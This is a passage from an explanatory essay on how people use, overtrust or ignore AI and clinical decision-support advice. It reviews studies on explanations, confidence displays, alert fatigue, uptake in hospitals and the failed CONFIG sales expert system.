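An explanation therefore has to let people find errors faster than they could by redoing the task, and even that may not be enough. In this example, the two-minute check takes less than half as long as the task, but accepting all the advice unchecked is still better. A check is worthwhile only if it takes less than a minute. If the advice were wrong only one time in twenty, the limit would be 15 seconds. As software becomes more accurate, people need to be able to check its explanations faster, unless the stakes also rise.

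### When checking becomes easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar argument in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits was the true way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the mistake.

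On small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the route drawn. Following a line was much easier than solving a maze of that size alone, which was slow. When the AI instead described its route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did without any explanation, whatever the size of the maze. The words contained the same information as the line, but participants had to match each one to a step in the maze.

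In an exploratory test, Vasconcelos and colleagues turned the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent, as we would expect if people weigh the effort of checking a suggestion against the reward for being right.

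These results are good evidence that overuse is partly a decision about effort. They are weaker evidence that explanations will reduce it in ordinary work, because the mazes were designed so that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. An AI that misreads an X-ray may produce an explanation with no obvious flaw. The blue line is especially artificial, because software that could detect its route crossing a wall could find another route instead of leaving the user to notice.

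### When explanations mainly persuade

Many earlier experiments had found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in eight of these experiments, the AI was more accurate than the people and would have done better alone than the people did with its help. Under those conditions, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand its advice better.

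*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations. It has a related weakness, because participants saw only correct advice and the study therefore could not test whether explanations would also persuade them to accept wrong advice.

Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right 84 percent of the time on the reviews and 65 percent on the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and others also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people.

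People with AI did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone, 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when the software also highlighted the words behind the answer. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, highlighting improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on those reviews, and participants learned the correct answer after each one, which may have made them more sceptical of the AI.

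Participants' descriptions of how they worked help explain the result. In a sample that Bansal and colleagues coded, 9 percent of those who had seen explanations said they used them to read faster, and 5 percent to check the AI's reasoning. Someone who reads only the highlighted words sees the evidence for the AI's answer and may miss the evidence against it.

Bansal and colleagues tried to correct this by highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. A person who doubts the AI still has to work out the right answer. The calculation above treats people as always able to do this, so it overstates the value of a warning that the AI may be wrong.

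### Reasons written by language models

Language models can now produce a fluent argument for almost any answer, but the argument may not describe how the model arrived at that answer. MYCIN's explanations did not have this problem, because they displayed the rules it had run.

People can also be convinced by reasons that had no part in producing the advice. For the logic questions, Bansal and colleagues explained the AI's answers with arguments written by a person who had no role in choosing those answers. That person wrote arguments for wrong options as well as right ones. Here too, the explanations lowered people's accuracy when the AI was wrong.

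*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a 2026 experiment on used-car prices with 240 participants. GPT-5.1 judged whether each asking price was reasonable in three separate requests, using the car's photographs, its specifications, or both. Some participants saw only the verdict based on both, while others saw all three. Showing all three raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.8 to 74.7 percent, but lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 percent. The change came from cases in which the photograph and specification verdicts agreed. People treated agreement as a sign that the advice was correct, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the verdict based on both was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the other two agreed.

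In this experiment, written reasons raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, but did not help them override wrong advice. Even the group with the most information was right only 66.9 percent of the time, less than the 75 percent it would have reached by always following the AI.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found that explanations also slowed people down. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge, with help from GPT-4, whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI was right in 80 percent of the cases participants saw.

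| Advice shown | Seconds per case (tutors / public) | Wrong when the AI was wrong, % (tutors / public) | Accuracy, % (tutors / public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5.9 / 6.9 | 66 / 76 | 70 / 74 |
| Answer and written reasons | 10.3 / 11.9 | 75 / 80 | 73 / 75 |
| Answer and highlighted text | 11.1 / 12.6 | 65 / 79 | 71 / 76 |

Written reasons increased overuse, while highlighting had no significant effect on it. Neither significantly improved accuracy, and both made people take roughly 70 to 90 percent longer. Not all the errors in the third column came from following the AI, since participants with no advice were also wrong in just over half of the cases that the AI got wrong.

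The most encouraging recent result comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right.

| Advice shown | Followed right answers (%) | Corrected wrong answers (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
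| Answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's reasons | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| Answer and expert-written reasons | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

People given ChatGPT-5's reasons used more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones, which is what a good explanation should achieve. These reasons were also the only kind of support that raised people's accuracy above the AI's 60 percent. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Even the best group left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

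The same approach did not work on visual puzzles, where people find the missing picture in a pattern. Cohen and colleagues gave these puzzles to 100 people in five groups, again with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. People who saw a language model's reasons followed 84.2 percent of its right answers but corrected only 16.2 percent of its wrong ones. That was the lowest correction rate of any kind of support, though the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant. In a smaller experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent without raising their confidence. Their confidence rose when they then saw an explanation, while accuracy stayed about the same (48.8 percent).

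The effort of checking may explain the difference. An LSAT question and the argument about it are both in words, and everything a reader needs to test the argument is on the page. On a visual puzzle, the reader has to match a verbal description to shapes, much as participants in the maze experiment had to match written directions to a route. An argument that readers can test can be useful even if it does not describe how the model found its answer. Accepting a model's statement that it detected a certain sign on a scan is riskier if the reader can't check the scan.

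### Explanations of a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested how well hospital clinicians in 13 American states used explanations. The clinicians read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations marked the parts of the patient's chest image that had influenced the AI.

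In Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they saw a normal AI's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw a deliberately biased AI's predictions, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The flaw was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

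A highlighted area lets a doctor check which part of the image the AI used. If that area is irrelevant, the doctor has to recognise this, decide to disregard the AI, and then make the diagnosis unaided. The explanation makes only the first of these steps easier. Diagnosis was a much harder and more realistic test than the mazes. The result is strong evidence against relying on highlighted images as a safeguard, though other kinds of explanation might still help.

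Later evidence on medical images is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 percent with the prediction and highlighting. The increase from adding highlighting was not statistically significant. Only eight of the studies in the review had a low risk of bias, and some of those measured understanding, trust or satisfaction, though people can rate an explanation highly on all three and still accept wrong advice.

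### Showing confidence

A simpler option is to display how likely the advice is to be right. This helps if the figures are accurate, so that about nine in ten answers with 90 percent confidence are correct. On the beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the AI got 24 of its 25 highest-confidence answers right, but only 18 of the other 25. Someone who is right 82 percent of the time alone, and who followed the AI on the first group and ignored it on the second, would get 24 + 0.82 × 25 = 44.5 of the 50 reviews right, or 89 percent. That is better than the person or the AI alone, and it matches what participants who saw the confidence figure achieved. The calculation assumes that people are equally accurate on both groups, but the reviews that are hard for the AI may also be hard for them.

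Confidence figures would not help people catch the one confident error, or any other mistake the AI makes with high confidence. Many systems also produce misleading figures. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's figures using separate examples before displaying them.

Users may also make poor use of a good probability estimate. On Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for each option scored 60.5 percent. They would have scored 69.5 percent if they had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was far enough ahead of its second, and otherwise kept their own. Cohen and colleagues calculated this after the experiment from the same participants' answers, so the rule still needs a test on new people. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, from 2023, found a similar advantage in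 chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Having the AI read each X-ray first and pass the uncertain ones to doctors was more accurate than either the AI or the doctors alone. With this approach, the software chooses which cases doctors see and decides the rest itself, so it is no longer only giving advice.

A percentage is quick to read, but people don't always like it. Participants rated probabilities clearer than explanations on the visual puzzles, but gave them the lowest ratings for understanding on the LSAT questions, where accuracy was no better than with the answer alone. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, 57 percent of people shown the confidence figure found the AI's help useful, compared with 70 percent of those who also saw highlights chosen by a person, even though the highlights did not make them significantly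 more accurate.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The other alternative is to make people think about the case before they can use the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of doing this, known as *cognitive forcing*, such as making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the results, people followed wrong advice less often, but they also followed correct advice less often. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose its software based on doctors' preferences might therefore choose a version they do worse with.

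Asking people to answer before they see advice can make them less likely to accept it when they should. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, 27 people answered each visual puzzle before seeing the AI's answer. They scored 37 percent alone and only about 50 percent after seeing the AI's answers, even though they had been told it was right about 76 percent of the time. The odds that they would adopt a conflicting answer fell by 42 percent for each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale. No group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much of this resistance came from answering first.

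Deciding first also gives up most of the time that the software might save. In the earlier example, doing every task before looking at the advice takes at least five minutes per task, while checking a 30-second explanation and redoing only the wrong answers takes an average of one and a half minutes. The extra time may be worth it for a rare and serious diagnosis, but hardly for every routine prescription.

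### Opening the tool and judging its advice

Researchers still know little about whether explanations make people more likely to consult advisory software, because all the experiments above gave participants the advice without their having to seek it out. Doctors said in 1981 that they wanted explanations, and many people still rate advice as more useful when it includes them. Explanations might therefore bring some users back, though the added reading time could put others off. A hospital could test this by installing the same program with explanations in some departments and without them in others, then counting how often doctors opened it over several months.

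The evidence is much better on whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. Explanations can help when users can quickly check them against something visible, such as a line on a maze or the text of a logic question. Otherwise, they have usually made people more willing to accept advice of any quality, or made little difference.

In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the software and the person disagreed in 260, and the software was right in 180 of those. An explanation that made the person follow all advice 10 percentage points more often in these disagreements would add 18 correct decisions and lose 8, a net gain of 10. One that made the person accept right advice 10 points more often and wrong advice 10 points less often would add 26. If the software then developed a fault and was right in only 80 of the 260 disagreements, the first explanation would reduce correct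 decisions by 10, while the second would still add 26.

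## Fit with the work: timing, effort and interruption

Participants in an experiment usually have one task and get advice when they need it, but a nurse in a clinic may have a queue of patients, a slow connection and a program that requires information nobody has entered. Good advice can then go unused even if the nurse trusts it and understands the reasons for it.

### Entering the data

MYCIN's users had to type 50 or 60 answers to give it the facts of a case, whereas much modern hospital software reads what staff have already put in the patient's record. This saves typing, but it makes the advice depend on how complete the record is. Kouri and colleagues found in a 2022 review, summarised by the blog Healthcare Economist, that uptake of clinical decision support averaged 34.2 percent. Uptake was higher where somebody had formally checked the availability and quality of the patient data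 the software needed. Only 12.4 percent of otherwise eligible studies reported uptake at all, so the true average could be quite different.

Having to type in data does not always put people off, because the effort can be small compared with the value of advice they need immediately. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) describes a program for adjusting insulin in intensive care that had no connection to the hospital's records. Nurses had to enter the patient's insulin rate, the glucose level and the time since the last measurement, and the program recommended a new dose. It improved patients' glucose control.

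### The heart-attack predictor

*Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument* (Corey and Merenstein, 1987) reports on a formula that took even less work. It estimates the probability that a patient with symptoms such as chest pain has acute cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart, as in a heart attack. The formula uses four facts from the patient's history and three from the electrocardiogram. In earlier research, an assistant worked out the probability on a programmable calculator and gave it to the doctor, and unnecessary admissions fell by 30 percent.

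Corey and Merenstein tried the formula in 1984–85 at a 250-bed community hospital in Pittsburgh, where doctors had to work out the probability themselves on a worksheet. During a randomised trial, staff enrolled 58 of 462 eligible patients, or 12.6 percent. Afterwards the researchers dropped the consent forms and let doctors take worksheets from a dispenser. Doctors used the worksheet for 2 of the next 71 eligible patients, or 2.8 percent.

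The fall is less steep than it looks. About half of the worksheets in the trial were control versions without the table of probabilities, so even then doctors had probably seen the predictor's probability for only about 6 percent of eligible patients.

Effort doesn't explain this well. The calculation took 30 to 60 seconds, and five of the six doctors who had used the predictor most said the time was not a problem. All six said they learned nothing new from the predictor, and none wanted to keep it. Some also trusted it less after noticing that it could give the same probability to a patient with an obvious heart attack on the electrocardiogram as to one with an old, less urgent abnormality.

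Corey and Merenstein suspect that the benefit was too rare for doctors to notice. A 30 percent cut in unnecessary admissions would change the decision for only about one patient in 16. At 30 to 60 seconds per patient, that is 8 to 16 minutes of work for each changed decision, which seems worthwhile if it spares someone a stay in coronary care. But about 15 of every 16 worksheets the doctor filled in would change nothing.

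The predictor's benefit in Pittsburgh was uncertain. Among 33 patients admitted to monitored beds with suspected ischaemia, the share who turned out not to have it was 39 percent without the predictor and 25 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The case is better evidence that people drop a tool if they rarely see it help than that they drop one that fits poorly with their work, although it is often told as the latter. *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998) tested a later version in ten emergency departments. In that version a computer calculated the probability, so doctors no longer needed the worksheet, though most of the Pittsburgh doctors had not minded using it.

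### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Practical obstacles mattered much more in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used a Google system to detect diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Previously, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches, often several weeks' worth at a time. Results typically came back one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking images by instant message, but an answer still usually took days. The new system could give a result during the patient's visit.

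The software often gave no result because Google had designed it to reject images below a certain quality, to protect its accuracy. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's account of the study. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing it.

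The clinics also had to upload each image, and several had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

None of these problems would lower the system's measured accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. It reports 94.7 percent accuracy for sight-threatening disease, and that 31.5 percent of patients got a referral, whether for eye disease, poor eyesight or an image too poor to grade. Suppose a program is right about 95 percent of the images it accepts but rejects 20 percent of all images. It reads 76 patients in 100 correctly and sends 20 others on a trip that many don't need. If it accepted poorer images, it would send fewer people on unnecessary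 trips but misread more eyes. The image quality it should require therefore depends partly on how far patients must travel to a specialist, which a laboratory test of accuracy doesn't measure.

### When the decision is already made

Advice can also arrive at the wrong moment in a consultation. *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (2025) reviewed nine studies, published between 2003 and 2021, of general practitioners' views on alerts. Some doctors said slow software or poor connections delayed alerts, which frustrated them and made errors more likely. A drug warning is harder to act on once the doctor and patient have agreed on a treatment. Similarly, many alerts from Epic's first sepsis model concerned patients whom doctors were already treating.

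Some alerts come too early, or during a different task. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, call this an "ambush". Their example is a vaccination reminder that pops up whenever a doctor opens the patient's record, even if the patient has come about something else. They also describe a pop-up meant to reduce overuse of a powerful antibiotic. It lists the drug's approved uses, but the doctor who sees it may be trying to stop a very sick patient from getting worse.

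### Who can act on the advice

A correct result helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Several of the Thai nurses told Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their readings of the images. These nurses hoped to use the AI's results partly as proof to persuade the doctors, who would make the next decision.

Sometimes another member of staff can do the work that a busy doctor would skip. Roshanov and colleagues describe a diabetes programme in 12 American clinics where a non-physician coordinator used software to find patients who were missing their targets. The coordinator printed a reminder before each visit, and a physician led a monthly meeting to review the clinic's results. Patients became more likely to have their feet, eyes and kidneys checked and to reach their targets. The software was only one part of the programme, so these improvements can't all be attributed to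 it.

*A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) found three trials that compared sending advice to doctors alone with also sending it to another type of staff. Including other staff raised the share of patients who received recommended care by about 4 to 5 percentage points. Results were much less consistent when the advice went to patients instead of professionals. In one study, patients who received the information directly made 14.7 percent more emergency department visits.

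### Does automatic advice work better?

*Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues, 2005), the best-known evidence on fit, reviewed 70 randomised trials and checked each system for 15 features that experts had recommended. The systems significantly improved practice in 68 percent of the trials. By far the strongest predictor of success was that advice appeared automatically in the clinician's workflow (p < 0.00001). Systems also did better if they gave a recommendation rather than just an assessment, gave it when and where the clinician was deciding, and used a computer to generate it.

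Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 succeeded. Roshanov and colleagues count 71 comparisons in the same review, 23 of them unsuccessful. By that count, about 18 of the other 39 succeeded, or 46 percent.

Most of the systems printed their advice about each patient, according to a summary of the review that Emerald published in 2006, so "automatic" did not usually mean a pop-up. At a hospital in Indianapolis in the 1970s, for example, a computer checked the records of the next day's patients each evening, and staff attached the printed reminders to the front of the patients' charts. Doctors saw the advice without opening a program, and it did not stop them from working.

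The analysis can't prove that automatic delivery caused the success. Each trial compared having a system with not having it, but nobody assigned automatic delivery at random. Teams that built automatic systems may also have had better advice, more money or keener doctors.

Suppose software developers ran 25 trials of their own systems and outsiders ran another 25. The developers' trials succeed 80 percent of the time and the outsiders' 40 percent, whether or not the advice is automatic. If 20 of the developers' trials test automatic systems but only 5 of the outsiders' do, 18 of the 25 trials of automatic systems succeed (72 percent), compared with 12 of the 25 others (48 percent). Automatic delivery appears to add 24 percentage points, even though it has no effect. A regression can correct for this only if it includes who ran the trial and everything else that differs between the trials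 of automatic systems and the others.

The example is realistic in one respect, since Roshanov and colleagues found that the odds of success were more than four times as high when a system's developers ran the trial. They also argue that Kawamoto and colleagues tested too many features with too few trials. A common rule of thumb is to have ten failures for every feature in the analysis, which would have required about 460 studies.

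When Roshanov and colleagues analysed 162 trials and limited their main analysis to six features, automatic delivery no longer predicted success. Systems that displayed advice inside electronic charts or ordering software were less likely to succeed than others, with about 0.37 times the odds. David Lobach, who had helped write the 2005 review, responded in *The road to effective clinical decision support* (2013) that knowledge of the field "may have taken a step backwards". *The perils of meta-regression to identify clinical decision support system success factors* (2015), which Kawamoto helped write, warns that this kind of analysis can mislead.

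A stronger test compares the same kind of software with and without a feature. Van de Velde and colleagues collected 66 such trials. The table shows some of their results alongside those of the three analyses across trials. The last two columns show differences in the percentage of patients who received recommended care.

| Feature | Kawamoto and colleagues | Roshanov and colleagues | Kwan and colleagues (95% interval) | Van de Velde and colleagues, direct comparisons |
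|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice appears without a request | Strongest predictor | No clear association | +2.4 (−3.5 to 8.2) | +22.2 (median of three trials) |
| User must respond or give a reason | Supported by direct experiments | 11 times the odds of success | +4.8 (0.1 to 9.6) | +0.1 (one trial); −2.0 (median of three) |
| Recommendation, not just an assessment | Predictor | – | 0.0 (−4.4 to 4.5) | −0.4 (one trial); +1.0 (one trial) |

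Automatic delivery probably helps, most simply because people see advice they would not have looked for. In one of the direct comparisons, the share of opportunities at which doctors accessed the advice was 11 percentage points higher when it appeared automatically. But the large 22.2-point figure comes from only three trials, and Van de Velde and colleagues rate their certainty in it as low. The evidence for making doctors respond to advice is weaker still, since the effect nearly vanished in direct comparisons.

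### A gain of six percentage points

Showing doctors advice does not mean that most will follow it. Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 trials, with 1.2 million patients, of software that gave advice on screen in a system doctors already used for their daily work. On average, the software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, 39.4 percent of patients received that care, so the software would bring the figure to about 45 percent.

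Results varied widely around the average. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 points or more, and one reported 62. Kwan and colleagues tested 18 features of the software and could not explain most of this variation. Systems whose designers had specifically considered users' workflow did only 1.2 points better than the rest, with an interval from −2.7 to 5.2. "Considered" may cover anything from a single meeting to months of observation, so this is weak evidence that workflow doesn't matter, though it does suggest that good intentions about workflow are not enough.

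Patients' health changed even less. In the 30 trials that reported such results, the share of patients who reached a target, such as a blood pressure target, rose by a median of 0.3 percentage points. Some recommended care is only weakly connected with health, and many trials were probably too small or too short to detect a benefit.

Kwan and colleagues expected AI-based tools to run into the same limit, because even an excellent prediction has to reach the doctor through an alert. That is plausible for a sepsis score, but less clear for a language-model assistant that doctors open when they have a question, because they have chosen the moment and want an answer.

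### Alert fatigue

Adding useful alerts can make a system less useful. Suppose a doctor sees 20 alerts a day, 4 of which matter, and reads 90 percent of them properly. The doctor catches 3.6 important alerts a day on average. The hospital then adds 30 more alerts, 2 of which matter, and the doctor starts to skim, reading only half of them properly. The doctor now catches an average of only 3 of the 6 important alerts each day. Each department that asked for a new alert may have had a good reason, but none is harmed by the attention its alert takes from the others.

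A doctor worn out by the number of alerts may skip even reliable kinds. Another correctly learns from experience that most alerts are irrelevant, but applies that lesson too broadly. Removing poor alerts would help both. Roshanov and colleagues cite an estimate that a hospital could eliminate up to a third of interruptive drug interaction alerts if its experts agreed on which ones were important.

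Alert fatigue may also explain why advice inside electronic records did worse in their analysis. A printed reminder on the front of a chart may be the only one there, whereas an alert in a modern record is one of many. Most trials don't reproduce that condition. Of the 129 trials that Kwan and colleagues reviewed, only 14 reported another decision support system running at the same time, and only 19 mentioned alert fatigue in their design. A hospital that installs an alert because it worked in a trial may therefore see a smaller effect than the trial did.

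### Interruptions and levels of severity

An *interruptive* alert blocks the screen until the user responds, while a *non-interruptive* one leaves the user free to continue. Roshanov and colleagues describe a New Zealand study in which an icon flashed slowly at the bottom of the screen when a doctor opened the file of a patient due for diabetes screening. The doctor could click it for a short message or leave it flashing.

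Interruptive alerts may change more decisions than non-interruptive ones. In Kwan and colleagues' analysis, their gain was 3.2 points larger, although the interval (−0.4 to 6.7) includes zero. The comparison also doesn't measure the drawbacks of interruption. Some general practitioners in the 2025 review said that constant interruptions endangered patients and made it harder to talk with them. Others valued alerts as a safety net on busy days.

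A sensible compromise is to interrupt doctors only for the most serious risks and display the rest quietly. This follows from the threshold rule, since a severe harm justifies an interruption at a lower probability than a mild one. General practitioners also said they preferred colours that clearly marked the level of risk. But Kwan and colleagues found only three trials of software whose appearance changed with urgency. The estimated effect was −0.5 points, with an interval from −11.4 to 10.4, which is too wide to tell whether severity levels are very helpful, harmful or neither.

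Making an alert hard to dismiss can do harm even when it works as planned. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert that warned doctors against prescribing a certain antibiotic with warfarin, which prevents blood clots. To override it, a doctor had to certify that the patient had a particular kind of pneumonia or contact the pharmacist. Doctors who got the alert dropped the order 57 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent in a control group whose doctors got a phone call from a pharmacist about the interaction.

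The researchers stopped the trial because the alert had inappropriately delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. By the usual measure, how often doctors complied, the alert was a great success. The researchers found the delays only because they also looked at what happened to patients.

### Use over months and years

Doctors may use a tool heavily in the first month and ignore it by the sixth, but so few studies report uptake that this is hard to check. Unusually, Corey and Merenstein kept measuring use after their trial ended. They suspect that the visible presence of researchers had kept use up during the trial, and the same could be true of many trials that didn't measure use afterward.

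The reviews show that decision support has not become more effective over the decades. In Kwan and colleagues' analysis, trials published from 2009 onwards reported gains 0.8 points smaller than earlier ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Roshanov and colleagues also found that systems tested after 2000 did no better than earlier ones. Computers became far better over this period, but hospitals also added more alerts, and doctors in the control groups were already providing more of the recommended care. These comparisons involve different doctors and different software, so they can't show whether individual doctors tire of a system.

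A hospital could check for fatigue by comparing each user's current use with their earlier use, as Ray and colleagues propose. It would also have to record changes to the software, because a fall in use might reflect new and worse alerts instead of fatigue. The Indianapolis system grew to hundreds of rules, so doctors who had used it for ten years were responding to a quite different system from the one they started with.

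### Accepting advice unread

Software that fits well into the work makes advice easy to accept, whether or not the advice is right. In Kwan and colleagues' analysis, systems that let doctors carry out the recommendation directly, for instance by placing the order, gained 4.4 points more than systems that did not (0.9 to 7.9). Roshanov and colleagues warn that when doctors must explain every override, some may accept a recommendation just to avoid giving a reason.

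In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the most careful reader followed advice in 90 percent of the disagreements where the advice was right and 40 percent of those where it was wrong. The table adds a second program, which is right only 70 percent of the time, again with independent errors.

| How the person uses the software | Correct decisions, 90% accurate software | Correct decisions, 70% accurate software |
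|---|---|---|
| Never opens it | 800 | 800 |
| Opens it in 30% of cases and reads carefully | 839 | 809 |
| Sees advice in every case and reads carefully | 930 | 830 |
| Sees advice in every case and accepts it unread | 900 | 700 |

With the better program, accepting all the advice unread gives 61 more correct decisions than careful but occasional use, but with the worse program it gives 100 fewer than never opening the software. A program could move from the first column to the second if, for example, a hospital began to treat different kinds of patients. The acceptance rate would stay at 100 percent, so a manager who watched only that figure would not notice the change.

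The risk is greater with an AI assistant that drafts orders or replies inside the patient's record, because only changing a draft takes effort. A hospital that introduces one should measure uptake and errors together. It could have experts review a random sample of drafts, then compare how often staff accepted good and bad drafts unchanged. If staff accept 95 percent of the good drafts and 93 percent of the bad ones, the assistant fits easily into their work, but they are catching few of its mistakes.

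## Incentives, liability and reputation

Someone who accepts an AI's draft without reading it saves their own time, while a patient or customer bears the consequences if the draft is wrong. The earlier rule for acting on a warning, *p* > *C*/*B*, left this out, because it compared the total cost of acting with the total benefit regardless of who bore the cost or got the benefit. Suppose that the user bears a share *c* of the cost and receives a share *s* of the benefit. The user then gains by acting only when

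*p* > (*c*/*s*) × (*C*/*B*).

If a user's share of the losses from following advice equals their share of the benefits, their threshold for following it is the right one for everybody. A user who bears most of the losses and gets little of the benefit will ignore advice that is worth following overall, and one whose losses fall mostly on other people will follow advice that isn't. Either can happen even when the user knows exactly how good the software is.

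### The CONFIG project

In the early 1980s, the manufacturing division of a large computer company began building CONFIG, an expert system for the company's sales representatives. McGraw Hill's *CompuSys*, a teaching case named after the company's pseudonym, covers the project to its end. Representatives had to specify the parts for each customer's computer, and their mistakes caused significant problems. CONFIG was meant to help them get the configuration right before quoting a price.

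The project's leaders, whom the case calls Tom Jones and George Smith, invited a few representatives to try a prototype between November 1981 and January 1982. The representatives complained that it was slow, hard to use and not connected to their quotation system. Jones and Smith promised to fix these problems and have CONFIG running in sales offices during 1983. At the end of that year it still wasn't running there, and the representatives said the engineers had not responded to their complaints.

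The engineers finally linked CONFIG to the quotation system in 1985, but representatives who used it found that their quotes took longer than those of colleagues who did not. Keil (2019), in *Identifying and Rescuing Seriously Troubled Projects*, charts the percentage of quotations that used CONFIG over 17 quarters, on a scale that stops at 5 percent. CONFIG therefore seems never to have handled more than about one quotation in twenty.

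Keil gives two reasons for this. The developers understood the sales process poorly, and the representatives had no incentive to use the system. The formula above shows how a tool can be good for a company and bad for its users. Suppose that CONFIG added half an hour to a quote, at a cost of $30, and that one quote in ten contained an error that would cost the company $1,000. The company should want its representatives to use CONFIG, because *p* is 10 percent and *C*/*B* is only 3 percent. But if a representative loses the whole half hour and suffers only a fifth of the damage from an error, their threshold is 15 percent, which is higher than *p*, so they will skip CONFIG.

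Forecasts of savings helped keep the project going. In 1982 the project team estimated that CONFIG would be worth $43.9 million over five years, after costs and with future amounts discounted at 20 percent a year. Later estimates, each for a new five-year period, were $55.7 million in 1985 and at least $41.1 million in 1987. Such savings depend on people using the software. The 1982 forecast included $10.4 million in costs, or about $6.2 million after discounting if the team spent it evenly, which implies savings of about $50 million. The project therefore needed about an eighth of the assumed use to break even. At a twentieth, it would have saved about $2.5 million and lost money overall.

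Jones and Smith had their own reasons to continue the project. Executives recalled that when surveys of the sales force had unfavorable results, the two leaders dismissed them as hearsay or asked for a repeat survey of the same people. One manager wrote "three whistle-blowing memos to three vice presidents" without effect. The company funded CONFIG as research, so it did not go through the normal budget review until 1992. That year Jones died and Smith left, and a new vice president looked at the project and stopped it. Keil also lists rivalry between sales and manufacturing among the reasons the project had lasted so long.

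### Was the interface at fault?

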